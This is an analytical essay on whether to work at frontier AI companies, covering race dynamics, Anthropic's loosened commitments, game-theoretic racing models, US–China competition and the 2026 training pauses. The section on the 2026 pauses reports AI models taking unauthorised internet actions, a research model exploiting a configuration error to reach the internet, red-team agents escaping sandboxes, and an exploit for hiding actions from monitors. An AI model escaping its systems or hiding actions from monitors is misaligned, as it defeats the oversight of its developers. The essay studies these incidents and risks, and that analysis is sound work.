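A technology can turn out well or badly even if its arrival is inevitable. In September 1983, Soviet early-warning systems reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer assessing the warning, correctly judged it a false alarm and did not report an attack. Nuclear weapons had already been invented, but his judgement may have prevented their use. Even if AI that can do every job is certain to come, people can still affect whether it obeys them, what tests it has to pass first and who controls it. *human agency at stake*,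 another reply, also accepts that automation is inevitable but denies that this is what limits human agency.

Luke Drago, in *Technocalvinism*, also disputes the history. He is a co-founder of Workshop Labs, which develops AI models for individual users. He points out that Mesoamerican peoples put wheels on toys but never used them for transport. Greek craftsmen built a mechanical computer in the second century BC, and nobody built anything as complex again for well over a thousand years. He also sees no reason why cyberattack tools have to come before cyberdefence tools. In his view, nobody could refute Mechanize's claim, because the company's founders can call any neglected technology unimportant.

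Some of Drago's examples, such as the late arrival of carts in Mexico, show only that inventions can come late, which Barnett and colleagues can accept. Mechanize claims only that its staff can bring its goal forward, so it has a reason to recruit even if the goal is inevitable, contrary to what Drago says. His cybersecurity example is stronger. If people could build either the attack or the defence first, their choice affects how much damage the attack does, even if both technologies are certain to arrive.

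The political scientists Fisher and Severini (2025) made a more general reply in *Making AI Inevitable*, before Mechanize's founders published their essay. They studied the belief that AI is bound to transform society and found that it rests on three assumptions: that machines can be intelligent and people can recognise it, that very long historical trends are a good guide to the future, and that technology will keep advancing exponentially. Someone who is 90 per cent sure of each, and treats them as independent, should be only 73 per cent sure of all three. AI's progress since then has made the first assumption easier to accept, but it hasn't shown that the design of AI or the date of its arrival is fixed.

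Fisher and Severini also argue that the belief that very capable AI is certain to arrive helps make itself true. Companies and governments that hold this belief want to build the AI first, and their competition makes it more likely to arrive. This is a good reason for the head of a company or government to question the belief. The argument is less useful to the engineer, since her doubts would not stop the competitors who still hold the belief.

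### Differential technology development

If the order of inventions matters, people can try to change it. Differential technology development means speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones, so that protection is ready when people need it. It applies Ord's idea of differential progress to particular inventions.

Drago's main example is renewable energy. For a long time, fossil fuels had no good substitute. Some people saw the harm from burning them and thought solar and wind power could become competitive, so governments subsidized the technology and investors funded it before it could survive without help. People would have generated electricity anyway, but they can now do it more cleanly at a competitive price.

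This worked partly because manufacturers learn as they produce more. Suppose solar power costs three times as much as coal power at first, and each doubling of total production cuts its cost by 20 per cent. After five doublings, it costs 3 × 0.8⁵, or about 0.98 times as much as coal. The subsidies can then end without reversing the change in what people use, because solar is now slightly cheaper.

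A safety method for AI could follow the same path. If a monitoring system makes a model much slower, only very cautious companies will use it. If engineers remove almost all of that slowdown, the system becomes attractive to careless companies too. In the alignment model, such work saves alignment time (α) without bringing AI much closer (δ).

The comparison with energy has limits. Industrialisation began long before climate change became dangerous, so people had decades to develop alternatives. With 4 years left, a protective technology that takes 10 years to become cheap comes too late. Drago admits that this kind of development is hard and needs money, focused effort and a clear view of the problem.

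He is also addressing a different problem from the engineer's. He wants AI that keeps people employable and powerful, such as assistants loyal to one user and small models that people run on their own computers. These might reduce the risk of a few companies holding all the power. But it isn't clear that they would stop a very capable system from escaping control, and spreading powerful models widely could make misuse harder to prevent.

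### What an insider can do

The engineer could try to change AI's direction from inside a frontier company by doing technical safety work, shaping the model's character and rules, influencing the company's decisions, publishing evidence of danger, supporting regulation, or helping the company set a good example. She will find it hard to tell whether she has succeeded, because even if the company becomes more careful after she joins, it might have done so without her.

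Technical safety work helps most when several companies use the results, so publishing a method can matter as much as finding it. A published paper is weak evidence of success. Much stronger evidence would be that a rival adopted the method and outside testers then found fewer failures in the rival's models, in situations that nobody had used in training. If the method also makes AI more capable, the contributor has to subtract that effect from the safety benefit.

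Carlsmith raises a serious objection to his own work on Claude's character and rules: most of the danger from misaligned AI comes from models that disobey their rules. He still thinks the work is worth trying, because a model could do great harm by following badly chosen instructions exactly. The content of the rules may also affect how well developers can get models to obey them, and that content also matters if powerful people try to misuse AI.

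If a tenth of a 60 per cent risk came from models that follow their rules, perfect rules would directly remove at most 6 percentage points. To test whether the rules make a difference, a company could train two copies of a model identically except for their rules, then compare how they behave in situations that neither set of rules covers.

An insider can also influence company decisions, such as when to release a model or how much computing power to give the safety team. Suppose the company will face one decision in the next four years that could lower the risk by half a percentage point. The engineer's 21-minute speedup adds 0.00008 of a percentage point to the risk, so her presence offsets this if it raises the chance of the right decision by about 1 in 6,000. Good evidence of her influence would be a record of what the managers had planned before she objected and what they then did.

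Even the head of a company has limited power to change its direction. After Carlsmith wrote that Anthropic might one day have to drop out of the race, a reader asked whether investors would replace Amodei. The reader noted that a trust controlled three of the company's five board seats as of November 2024, so investors alone could not remove him. But a large enough majority of shareholders might be able to change the trust's terms first.

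An AI company can change what outsiders do by publishing evidence of danger. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) used the company's internal data to argue that AI was already speeding up AI development, and suggested a global system for slowing or pausing development if necessary. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* reported that the company gave few details, though it offered arms-control agreements on nuclear missiles as a loose model.

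Publishing such figures can also speed AI up. Anthropic reported that its engineers ship about eight times as much code per quarter as they did a few years ago, which can worry legislators but also attract investors. The engineer therefore can't learn much from press coverage about whether the publication did good. She can judge this better by looking for a government or company that made a safer decision and cited the evidence as its reason.

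Companies can also support laws that bind their competitors. California and New York already require frontier companies to publish test results and explain how they assess catastrophic risks. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes adding regular reports on overall risk and checks by independent evaluators. Amodei conceded in June 2026 that the transparency laws and chip export controls that safety advocates had supported until then were not enough. A company's lobbying has worked if it leads legislators to pass a stricter law for every frontier company than they otherwise would have. The company's private requests for amendments are better evidence of this than its public statements.

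### The race to the top

Anthropic's founders hoped the company would also change the industry by example. Amodei calls this a race to the top, and in November 2026 he explained how he thinks it works. Other companies can adopt safety methods Anthropic publishes. Responsible practices attract talented staff, which gives competitors a reason to copy those practices. Public analysis of the risks helps society oversee the whole industry. He says the phrase does not mean hurrying to build safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI.

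Amodei's main example is recruitment. Many people joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice, which he calls X. When a candidate accepts an offer, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down that X was the reason. He reports that after a few candidates do this, those companies almost always become much more interested in X. He sometimes sees a similar effect with customers and the media.

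Outsiders can't easily check this account, since job candidates have these conversations in private. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, likes the mechanism but worries that it could give a false signal. Candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic may praise X because they think they should, and rivals may then overestimate how much recruits care about it. He still thinks the effects are usually good.

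A company can reduce risk more through rivals copying its practices than through its own models, as the founder's company from the earlier example shows. It supplied 10 per cent of the field's effort and, counting its rivals' reaction, added 0.6 of a percentage point to the risk. Suppose the total risk is 60 per cent and each company accounts for a share of it in proportion to its effort. The new company is then responsible for 6 points and its rivals for 54. If its careful practices make its own models 10 per cent less dangerous, they remove 0.6 of a point, which only offsets the risk it added. If rivals copy those practices with half the effect, their models become 5 per cent less dangerous, which removes another 2.7 points.

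Amodei admits that while a leading company can do more to raise other companies' standards, "being ahead also accelerates the field". He says Anthropic has spent six years trying to manage this tension and has made many mistakes. He adds that the race to the top still works for a company that is behind, but less powerfully.

Whether being in the lead is worthwhile depends on the size of the two effects. Suppose rivals would copy the founder's practices a quarter as well if her company were in second place, and half as well if it were in first. Taking the lead would then remove a further 1.35 points of risk. If each year of acceleration adds 2 points of risk, that reduction would offset about eight months of extra acceleration. Amodei believes Anthropic's record supports its strategy, but he has no measurement of either effect.

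### What rivals copied and what Anthropic weakened

The best example of AI companies copying a competitor is the spread of Anthropic's 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, which required stronger safeguards as models became more dangerous. OpenAI and Google DeepMind later published similar policies. Anthropic probably influenced them, but governments were asking companies for such policies at the time, so some rivals might have written one anyway.

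Rivals did not follow Anthropic's early decision to hold back a release. The company trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and kept it for safety research, and OpenAI released ChatGPT that November.

| Anthropic's practice | What rivals did | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Kept its first Claude model for research (2022) | OpenAI released ChatGPT | Anthropic released Claude in 2023 and said that its best model led the field in 2024 |
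| Published a policy tying safeguards to dangerous capabilities (2023) | OpenAI and Google DeepMind published similar policies | Anthropic loosened several commitments and dropped its pledge to pause |
| Committed to embedded evaluators (2026) | OpenAI pledged to match the commitment | Anthropic began working with evaluators |

Mikhail Samin, a critic who wants Anthropic's staff to put more pressure on its leaders, argued in 2025 that the company could not be trusted to keep its commitments when faced with competition. In October 2023, Anthropic promised to define the tests for each new level of danger before training models at the level below. It removed this promise a year later without announcing it. In May 2025, a week before releasing Claude Opus 4, it also loosened a security standard so that it no longer required protection against theft by employees with access to the systems that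 run a model.

Samin adds that early investors, including Dustin Moskovitz, came away from talks with Amodei believing Anthropic would not push the frontier of AI capability. Some employees later said this had been a priority at the time but never a formal commitment. Carlsmith notes that Anthropic made sacrifices to avoid pushing the frontier, which suggests its reluctance was sincere. He thinks giving up a sincere intention is different from breaking a promise. But if the company did make a promise and break it, he would trust its other safety commitments less.

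Anthropic's record on regulation is also mixed. In 2024 it asked for changes to SB 1047, a California AI safety bill, so that the state could sue a company only after a catastrophe or when one was imminent. It argued that safety practices were still too new for the law to prescribe. By Samin's count, legislators fully met five of Anthropic's nine requests and partly met three more, but the company never formally supported the bill.

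Samin thinks these cases form a pattern. If Anthropic's leaders were just learning from experience, some of their changes of mind should have made the company more careful, but he sees nearly all of them making it less careful. If five changes were independent and equally likely to strengthen or weaken safety, all five would weaken it only about 3 per cent of the time. That figure overstates his case because he chose the examples and the changes were not independent. They may all reflect the same commercial pressure, although that pressure is what he is warning about.

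Anthropic has since made some changes in the other direction. In 2026 it delayed some of its training, and Amodei called for laws that would limit how fast companies can advance AI. In September he also committed the company to the first step of his plan, which is to have embedded evaluators. These evaluators come from outside organisations but have nearly the same access as employees. Ordinary outside testers see a model the company has chosen to show them, while an embedded evaluator could also learn about models still in training and warnings from staff.

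By November, according to Amodei, Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, and a White House accord had advocated similar steps across the industry. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had pledged in September that his company would match Anthropic's commitment, the news agency ANI reported. This looks like a race to the top, though the attack on Hugging Face had also put OpenAI under pressure to act. To judge whether a rival that pledges to match Anthropic has done so, outsiders would need to know who its evaluators are, what they can see and whether they can publish criticism without permission.

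Public exposure has sometimes led companies to change their practices without anyone setting an example. In May 2024, people outside OpenAI learned that it had made departing staff sign secret agreements not to criticise it, and it withdrew them. Anthropic had similar agreements and did not address them publicly until July, after a critic revealed them.

### The world with and without Anthropic

A company with a mixed record can still do more good than harm. Carlsmith prefers a world with Anthropic to one without it because he thinks frontier companies are unusually well placed to take some valuable actions, and that Anthropic is unusually likely to take them. His examples include sharing alignment research on frontier models, demonstrating alarming behaviour in those models, pushing for better industry norms and supporting the right regulations or pauses. He thinks these benefits outweigh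 Anthropic's contribution to competition and faster progress, though he is less sure than he would like to be.

He distrusts any account of Anthropic's good influence that depends on the company acting at great cost to its business. This weakens his own case, because some of the actions he lists, such as supporting a pause, could be very expensive.

He warns that we should consider what Anthropic's staff would otherwise be doing, and this can change the result a great deal. Suppose 150 of the field's 500 safety researchers work there, and 120 of them would otherwise have done equally good safety work elsewhere. Anthropic's existence then adds only 30 safety researchers. The same correction applies to the harm, since many of Anthropic's capability researchers would otherwise have worked for OpenAI or Google.

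Carlsmith also accepts that Anthropic may employ too many of the people who care about safety. They may come to think alike or hesitate to criticise the company, and some would do more good in government or at another developer. He decided to join anyway because he thought the job there suited him better.

Carlsmith writes that, to a first approximation, an employee strengthens whatever the company is already doing, so someone who joins a harmful company should expect to do harm. But he thinks a particular employee's work can outweigh that harm by pushing in a better direction.

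One reader thought Carlsmith had written a full justification for not joining Anthropic and then drawn the opposite conclusion, and suggested that Carlsmith could do more good as a lobbyist or diplomat working for an international treaty. Another reader replied that Carlsmith had weighed the arguments differently. Carlsmith agrees that restraining AI development is extremely important, but thinks somebody also has to learn how to make AI safe, since many forms of restraint are meant to allow time for that work. He adds that insiders can also support restraint by sharing credible evidence of danger and backing regulation.

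### The case for always refusing

In a forum post, Joe Rogero advised engineers to always refuse jobs at frontier companies. He thinks most of the safety work there helps a company keep building stronger models or gives it an excuse to. Even if an engineer made an important discovery, her contract might prevent her from taking it elsewhere.

He also doubts that she could change the company from within. She would have to gain an influential position, keep her own judgement, argue against the company's financial interests and survive the backlash. Many safety-minded people at OpenAI left, some because they had too little support. She may hope to warn the public at a critical moment, but perhaps only senior staff would see the crucial information. She would probably get only one chance, and evidence that alarms her might not persuade anyone else.

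Some people expect to do good by taking a job that would otherwise go to someone less careful. Rogero replies that this works only if they add little to AI capabilities, make a real difference to safety and have no better way to help elsewhere. He thinks the last condition is clearly not met, because many policymakers are privately worried about AI and most Americans support regulating it.

Rogero's "always" is hard to defend when applied to safety researchers. He himself credits Anthropic and Google DeepMind with landmark alignment research and much of the world's work on interpretability. In the earlier example, a safety researcher saves about seven hours of alignment work and brings AI forward by 21 minutes at most. To argue that she does harm, Rogero would have to show that her research saves almost no useful work or that her presence makes the company more dangerous, perhaps by reassuring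 people who would otherwise have demanded stricter rules.

His argument is much stronger against capability jobs, because the engineer has to compare the job with her best alternative. If she could do equally useful safety research outside the company, taking the capability job means the world loses seven hours of alignment work as well as the 21 minutes. She then has to lower the risk by 0.0017 percentage points to break even, about 21 times as much as before. To do this by influencing the decision worth half a percentage point, she has to raise the chance of the right choice by about 1 in 300. A senior manager might be able to do that, but a new engineer probably could not.

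### Whether the top is high enough

Mowshowitz doubts that the race to the top is worth winning. He calls Anthropic's present standard of safety "woefully inadequate" and points out that the company is also racing towards superintelligence, so its example encourages rivals to compete on capabilities as well as safety. He thinks Amodei's strategy makes sense only if good engineering and moderate caution can reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

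An inadequate practice can still help. In the founder's example, rivals who made their models only 5 percent less dangerous removed 2.7 percentage points of risk. Mowshowitz accepts that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems. He also agrees with Amodei that states should be free to pass stricter laws than the federal government, and that AI companies should remain liable for harm they cause.

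But the founder's example assumes that the practices still work on very capable AI. If safeguards that control today's models fail completely on stronger ones, rivals who copy them don't reduce the risk, and the added 0.6 of a point remains. Mowshowitz's objection is therefore strongest for someone who thinks alignment needs many more years of work, but a person who expects existing methods to be nearly sufficient can reasonably value the example much more highly.

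Mowshowitz also uses Amodei's admission that the race to the top works from second place. If it works almost as well from there, Anthropic could give up some of its lead and keep most of its influence. Under the founder's figures, second place halves the copying, so the company would need to slow the whole field by about eight months to make up for the loss, and by longer if a more careless company took its place.

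## Whether holding back gives the lead to less careful developers

A company that slows down to be careful may fall behind one that doesn't. Leaders of frontier companies have used this as a reason to keep going, and American officials say much the same about China. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Rivals will continue whatever the careful developer does.
2. They are less careful.
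3. Whoever leads largely decides how very capable AI turns out.
4. Restraint by the careful developer therefore raises the risk of catastrophe.

All three premises can be true and the conclusion false, because restraint also gives everyone more time. Suppose the risk is 50 per cent if the careful company builds very capable AI first and 60 per cent if a rival does. The careful company has a 30 per cent chance of being first and supplies 30 per cent of the field's effort. If it stops all work for six weeks, with λ at 0.5, the field moves about 16 per cent more slowly and is delayed by about a week. If each year of delay lowers the risk by 2 percentage points, that week lowers it by 0.04 of a point. Each percentage point drop in the company's chance of being first raises the risk by 0.1 of a point. The pause therefore raises the overall risk if it reduces that chance by more than about 0.4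 percentage points.

This is a very low threshold, which explains why the argument persuades people inside frontier companies. But it assumes that the company achieves nothing during the six weeks. If the company uses that time to cut the risk from its own AI from 50 to 49 per cent, its chance can fall by about 3 percentage points before the pause does more harm than good.

### Companies

In July 2026, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* described developers who agreed that a slowdown might soon be necessary but thought none of them could risk starting one alone. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if neither did.

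If one company pauses, its rivals will probably continue, but their pace may change. A company that hurries because it fears being overtaken has less reason to hurry when its competitor slows down. Another might see a chance to take the lead and speed up. Nobody has measured which reaction is more common.

The difference in care between companies may also be smaller than their reputations suggest. In *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, Liu (2026) notes that Anthropic disclosed three intrusions by its own models during safety tests in the same month as the attack on Hugging Face. In August, Britain's AI Security Institute reported that the latest models from both Anthropic and OpenAI had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during a routine test. If the careful company's AI is only 2 points less risky than its rivals', the six-week pause, even if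 it achieves nothing else, does harm only if it lowers the company's chance of being first by about 2 percentage points or more.

It also matters who would take the lead. If Anthropic pauses and OpenAI moves ahead, the relevant comparison is between how careful those two companies are, even if developers further behind are more reckless.

Developers follow one another closely. Epoch AI estimated in late 2025 that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trailed the best models by about three months on average. With gaps this small, a company can lose its lead by pausing briefly, but the lead is also worth less because others will soon be able to build the same thing.

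Suppose five developers build very capable AI within a few months of each other, and each has an independent 20 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67 per cent. If one of the five makes its AI perfectly safe, the risk falls only to 59 per cent. The leader decides the outcome only if it can use its AI to stop the others from causing a catastrophe, or if they copy its precautions. Otherwise the risk depends on the standards of every developer, including those who finish later.

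### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and the researcher Carl Shulman, gives the standard mathematical model of this problem. Several teams compete to build AI, and each decides how much speed to give up for safety. Each team has a level of skill, c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Its score is

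c − s,

and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A larger μ means that skill matters more to the result and cutting corners matters less.

A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins as long as the AI is safe. If e is 1, it considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

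Suppose there are n teams and none knows anyone's skill, including its own. If all choose the same level of safety, each has a 1 in n chance of winning. A team that adds a small amount x of safety gains x ÷ n, because its AI is more likely to be safe if it wins. But its chance of winning falls by x ÷ μ, and each lost victory costs it s − (1 − e) × s, which is e × s. The gain and the loss balance when

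s = μ ÷ (n × e),

with s never going above 1. If μ and e are both 1, two teams each choose a safety level of one half, so the risk of disaster is 50 per cent. A third team reduces safety to one third and raises the risk to 67 per cent.

If everyone knows everyone's skill, the leader's safety level, s, depends on its margin over the runner-up, Δ. The runner-up can win only by choosing a safety level below s − Δ, so winning is worth at most s − Δ to it, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − e) × s. These are equal when s = Δ ÷ e, so the leader can choose that level, up to a maximum of 1, without giving the runner-up a reason to overtake by cutting safety. Averaging over the possible margins gives the last column of the table, in which μ is 1.

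| Teams | Enmity (e) | Risk if nobody knows anyone's skill | Risk if everyone knows everyone's skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 42% |
| 3 | 0.5 | 33% | 53% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% |
| 3 | 1 | 67% | 75% |

In the model, more teams and greater enmity both raise the risk. More surprisingly, so does information about where each team stands, because a team that doesn't know its position takes moderate precautions, while one that knows it is barely ahead takes almost none. In reality, developers also need information about one another to agree on limits and check that everyone keeps them. The model leaves out such agreements and anything developers learn from one another's accidents.

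### A careful newcomer in the model

In the model, a company founded to be more careful than the incumbents may do little to reduce the risk. Suppose two teams are already racing with μ and e at 1, nobody knows anyone's skill, and the risk is 50 per cent. A newcomer that always chooses a safety level of 1 is so much slower that it wins only about 4 per cent of races. The incumbents are now slightly less likely to win, so they have less to gain from safety and reduce it from 50 to 48 per cent. The total risk stays at almost 50 per cent.

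If a newcomer starts out just as careful but then competes like everyone else, the risk rises to 67 per cent. Anthropic's critics think the company has done this as it has loosened its commitments.

The model also shows that a newcomer could help by reducing enmity, for example by convincing rivals that it would share the benefits of AI if it won. If enmity falls from 1 to 0.5, the risk with three teams is 33 per cent, lower than it was with two. A newcomer could also help by reducing the speed that teams lose to safety. If careful practices attract good staff and customers, as Amodei says they do, a team gives up less speed for each unit of safety. Halving that loss has the same effect as doubling μ, and also reduces the risk with three teams to 33 per cent.

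A newcomer with a large lead could also be careful, since it could use the extra time to make its AI safer. But it would first have to gain that lead, which speeds up the field, and then be willing to use it for safety. This gives the engineer a stronger reason to join the leading company only if she has reason to think it will slow down when it matters.

### Governments and the race with China

The argument has most influenced American policy towards China. In 2024, a commission that advises the US Congress recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable as the best people in every kind of thinking. The government's 2025 AI Action Plan says the United States and its allies must win the race. In September 2026, President Donald Trump said, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" The White House has also taken steps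 towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed.

The philosophers and political theorists Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung conclude in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. If they are right, the claim that rivals will keep going even if others hold back is weaker for states than for companies. China will go on developing AI, but a government can want useful AI throughout its economy without trying to reach superintelligence first.

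In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) set out the assumptions that advocates of racing need: AGI is feasible soon, controlling it would give a country a decisive strategic advantage (enough power to dominate the world completely), it matters a great deal which country gains that advantage, and a rival is already racing or likely to start. They first grant these assumptions and argue that racing is still a mistake, even for a country that cares only about itself.

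The argument begins with a prisoner's dilemma between two countries. Each gets 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Only the order of these numbers matters to the argument. Each country does better by racing, whatever the other does, but these payoffs leave out the danger that racing creates for the racer.

Suppose each country that races creates a danger that costs both countries 1.5. The payoffs to one country become:

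| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 3 | −1.5 |
| Race | 2.5 | −1 |

Each country now does best by copying the other, and holding back is the better choice if it thinks its rival is more likely than not to do the same. If the cost is above 2, holding back is best whatever the rival does. If it is below 1, the original dilemma remains. The case for racing therefore depends on both how dangerous racing is and how bad losing would be.

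Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that racing may be justified against an opponent who is certain to race, but they consider such certainty implausible. A country can influence what its opponent does through cooperation, deterrence or its own example, and a government that announces a race makes the opponent more likely to join.

They think the dangers are large because there are several, resting on different assumptions. Misaligned AI might take over, or the group that controls aligned AI might abuse it. A country might start a war to stop its rival from reaching AGI. A series of disruptions might leave societies unable to recover, or people might hand over so many decisions to AI that they can no longer take them back. Someone who dismisses one of these dangers still has to consider the others. However, their paper defines a catastrophe as at least 100 million deaths or something comparably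 bad, which includes events humanity could recover from.

Rendall and colleagues concentrate on three risks: losing the race, starting a war and losing control of AI. They argue that a race could lead to war long before anyone builds superintelligence. Governments cannot count AI as easily as missiles and planes, so both sides in a crisis might believe they are stronger. A government might also fear that its rival's AI will soon find its submarines and mobile missile launchers, leaving it unable to retaliate against a nuclear attack. The political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures could keep these weapons hidden, even from a superintelligence. But a government that wrongly believes it is about to lose its deterrent may still attack first.

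Rendall and colleagues recommend that the United States make AI safer, both unilaterally and through cooperation, and avoid provoking China into a race. The United States can follow this advice without trusting China. It gains from more careful development whatever China does, as long as that care lowers the risk of losing control by more than it raises the risk of falling behind.

### The case that a Chinese lead is the greater danger

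People who favour staying ahead reply that China's present restraint is weak evidence of how it will act later. Its leaders could change their minds once superintelligence looks close, and a country that has slowed down may not be able to respond in time. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose 2024 forecast reportedly influenced policymakers in Washington, wrote that the survival of the free world would be at stake. An authoritarian government with a decisive advantage could make its rule permanent, and nobody elsewhere would be strong enough to oppose it.

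Sam Altman made a related case in a 2024 newspaper article, saying the world had to choose between democratic and authoritarian AI, according to Ma (2024) in *Sam Altman issues call to arms to ensure ‘democratic AI’ will defeat*. Amodei gives the same danger as one of his reasons for rejecting a pause.

This is a serious reply, but its force depends on how likely developers are to keep control of AI at all. If AI escapes human control, it makes no difference which country built it. Suppose racing brings very capable AI forward by a year and so adds 2 percentage points to a 60 per cent risk of catastrophe. Suppose also that a Chinese victory with AI under control would be half as bad as a catastrophe. Only 40 per cent of outcomes leave AI under control, so racing has to reduce China's chance of winning by at least 10 percentage points to be worthwhile:

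0.10 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.02.

If the starting risk is only 10 per cent, a reduction of about 4.4 points is enough. Someone who expects alignment to fail should therefore find the China argument less persuasive than an optimist does, although people often use it to answer pessimists. If Chinese developers would also run a 70 per cent risk, compared with 60 per cent for American developers, the threshold falls from 10 points to 8.

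The advocates' best point is that a lead gives a careful country time to slow down. Epoch AI estimated in early 2026 that Chinese models had trailed American ones by about seven months on average since 2023. If American developers together used all of that time for safety work, and the work lowered the risk by 2 points a year, the risk would fall by about 1.2 points and China would only draw level. A country with no lead would fall behind if it slowed down for safety.

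Besides racing, the United States can widen its lead over China by restricting exports of advanced chips and preventing the theft of American models. Mowshowitz supports both slowing China and taking precautions at home, and thinks America's lead is large enough to allow those precautions. Amodei also wants to keep export controls while seeking an agreement with China on safety. Both accept most of the China argument but reject the conclusion that American companies must go as fast as they can.

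### The pauses and delays of 2026

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped or delayed important work while their rivals continued. The three main interruptions to training were short.

| Developer and period | Length | What stopped | What the developer did with the time | What rivals did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer | Two weeks, with the largest planned run on hold for longer | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Secured its research systems, expanded monitoring and ran smaller tests | Meta kept pushing ahead |
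| OpenAI, September | 11 days, ending on 1 October | Training and internal use of its most capable models | Had AI agents try to break out of its systems, then repaired the weaknesses | Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September |
| Anthropic, November to January | At least six weeks | Pretraining of its next model | Worked on protecting the model from theft and on alignment | OpenAI listed GPT-6.2 models on 18 November |

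OpenAI's summer pause followed the attack on Hugging Face. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) explains that the company also had early evidence that its upcoming model, Astra, might be able to carry out critically dangerous cyberattacks. OpenAI stopped using frontier models for research tasks that could run code or reach the internet, then restarted these tasks one by one on more secure systems, starting with safety and alignment projects. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) also reports that the company shifted resources towards safety.

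Some of the burden on OpenAI will last. It estimates that its new monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing power needed to run the models it covers. Engineers have to pause suspicious activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alarm was false. The two-week pause covered some of the training for Astra, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*. OpenAI's largest planned run was still on hold when the company announced the pause on 18 August. PYMNTS contrasted the pause with Meta's behaviour in its headline, *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*.

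The September pause began after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI then set teams of agents to look for ways out of its systems. The agents found previously unknown software flaws, moved between machines and reached the live internet, so the company had specific repairs to make before restarting. Separately, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, found an exploit that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from OpenAI's monitors. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI said it had fixed the weaknesses in its live safeguards, but the two groups had not checked the repairs.

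On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved the start of its next pretraining run from November to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. techtrenches.dev's *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical account, points out that Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month" to investors in October. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) records that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 models had appeared on a marketplace for AI models less than two weeks before Amodei's announcement.

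People outside Anthropic can't easily tell how it used the computing power set aside for the run. It could have used those chips to serve customers, improve existing models or run alignment experiments. If it used them mostly for other capability research, the delay may slow the field by only the two or three days that Lifland estimated.

The companies also delayed releases. Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June, and Amodei later wrote that this probably gave up much of its several-month lead. OpenAI slowed the release of Astra in August. Holding back a finished model costs revenue but may barely slow research.

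The releases in the table are weak evidence that pausing made any company lose the lead. Anthropic must have trained Opus 5.5 before OpenAI's September pause began. OpenAI's summer pause also came too late to affect its own next release, though Liu reports that Altman expected it to delay later models. Measuring the effect would require comparing the companies' models months later and working out how they would have compared without the pause.

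OpenAI says its September pause came "at a real competitive cost", and Anthropic warned investors that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors. Neither company has published an estimate of the effect. Financial results don't show a severe penalty. Anthropic held back Mythos for most of the second quarter of 2026 and took in more than $11.5 billion that quarter, compared with OpenAI's $6.7 billion, though it might have earned more if it had released the model. Anthropic's shares rose by about 7 per cent on the day its pretraining delay made headlines, but index funds also had to buy them that day.

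Outsiders can't confirm much of this. techtrenches.dev notes that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date for pretraining, although a false statement to investors would carry legal risk. Liu quotes some Chinese readers who suspected that companies might blame safety for training runs that had gone badly. OpenAI's September pause is easier to believe because the company disclosed specific flaws, including one that outsiders could check, in a widely used data-compression tool.

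Three short pauses can show that a company can stop some of its most important training and remain at the frontier, but they are too few to establish that pausing is safe for its competitive position. Even if a company had a one in four chance of losing the lead each time it paused, it would keep the lead through all three pauses 42 per cent of the time. OpenAI also had strong reasons of its own to repair insecure systems, so its pauses are weak evidence about whether a company would stop for six months to reduce a danger that mainly threatens others.

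### Anthropic's dropped pledge

Anthropic once promised to pause training if its models became too capable for it to control. It withdrew that promise from its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). The company gave the race argument as its reason, saying that the world could end up less safe if one developer paused to put safeguards in place while others went ahead.

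Anthropic's change to its promise to pause makes sense if pausing would hand the lead to a less careful developer. But Anthropic already had rivals when it made the promise, and they were as likely to continue then as they are now. The promise was useful because it didn't depend on what rivals did, so staff, legislators and competitors could rely on the company to stop at a known point and could object if it didn't. Without it, they depend on Anthropic's judgement at a time when the company would have the most to lose by stopping.

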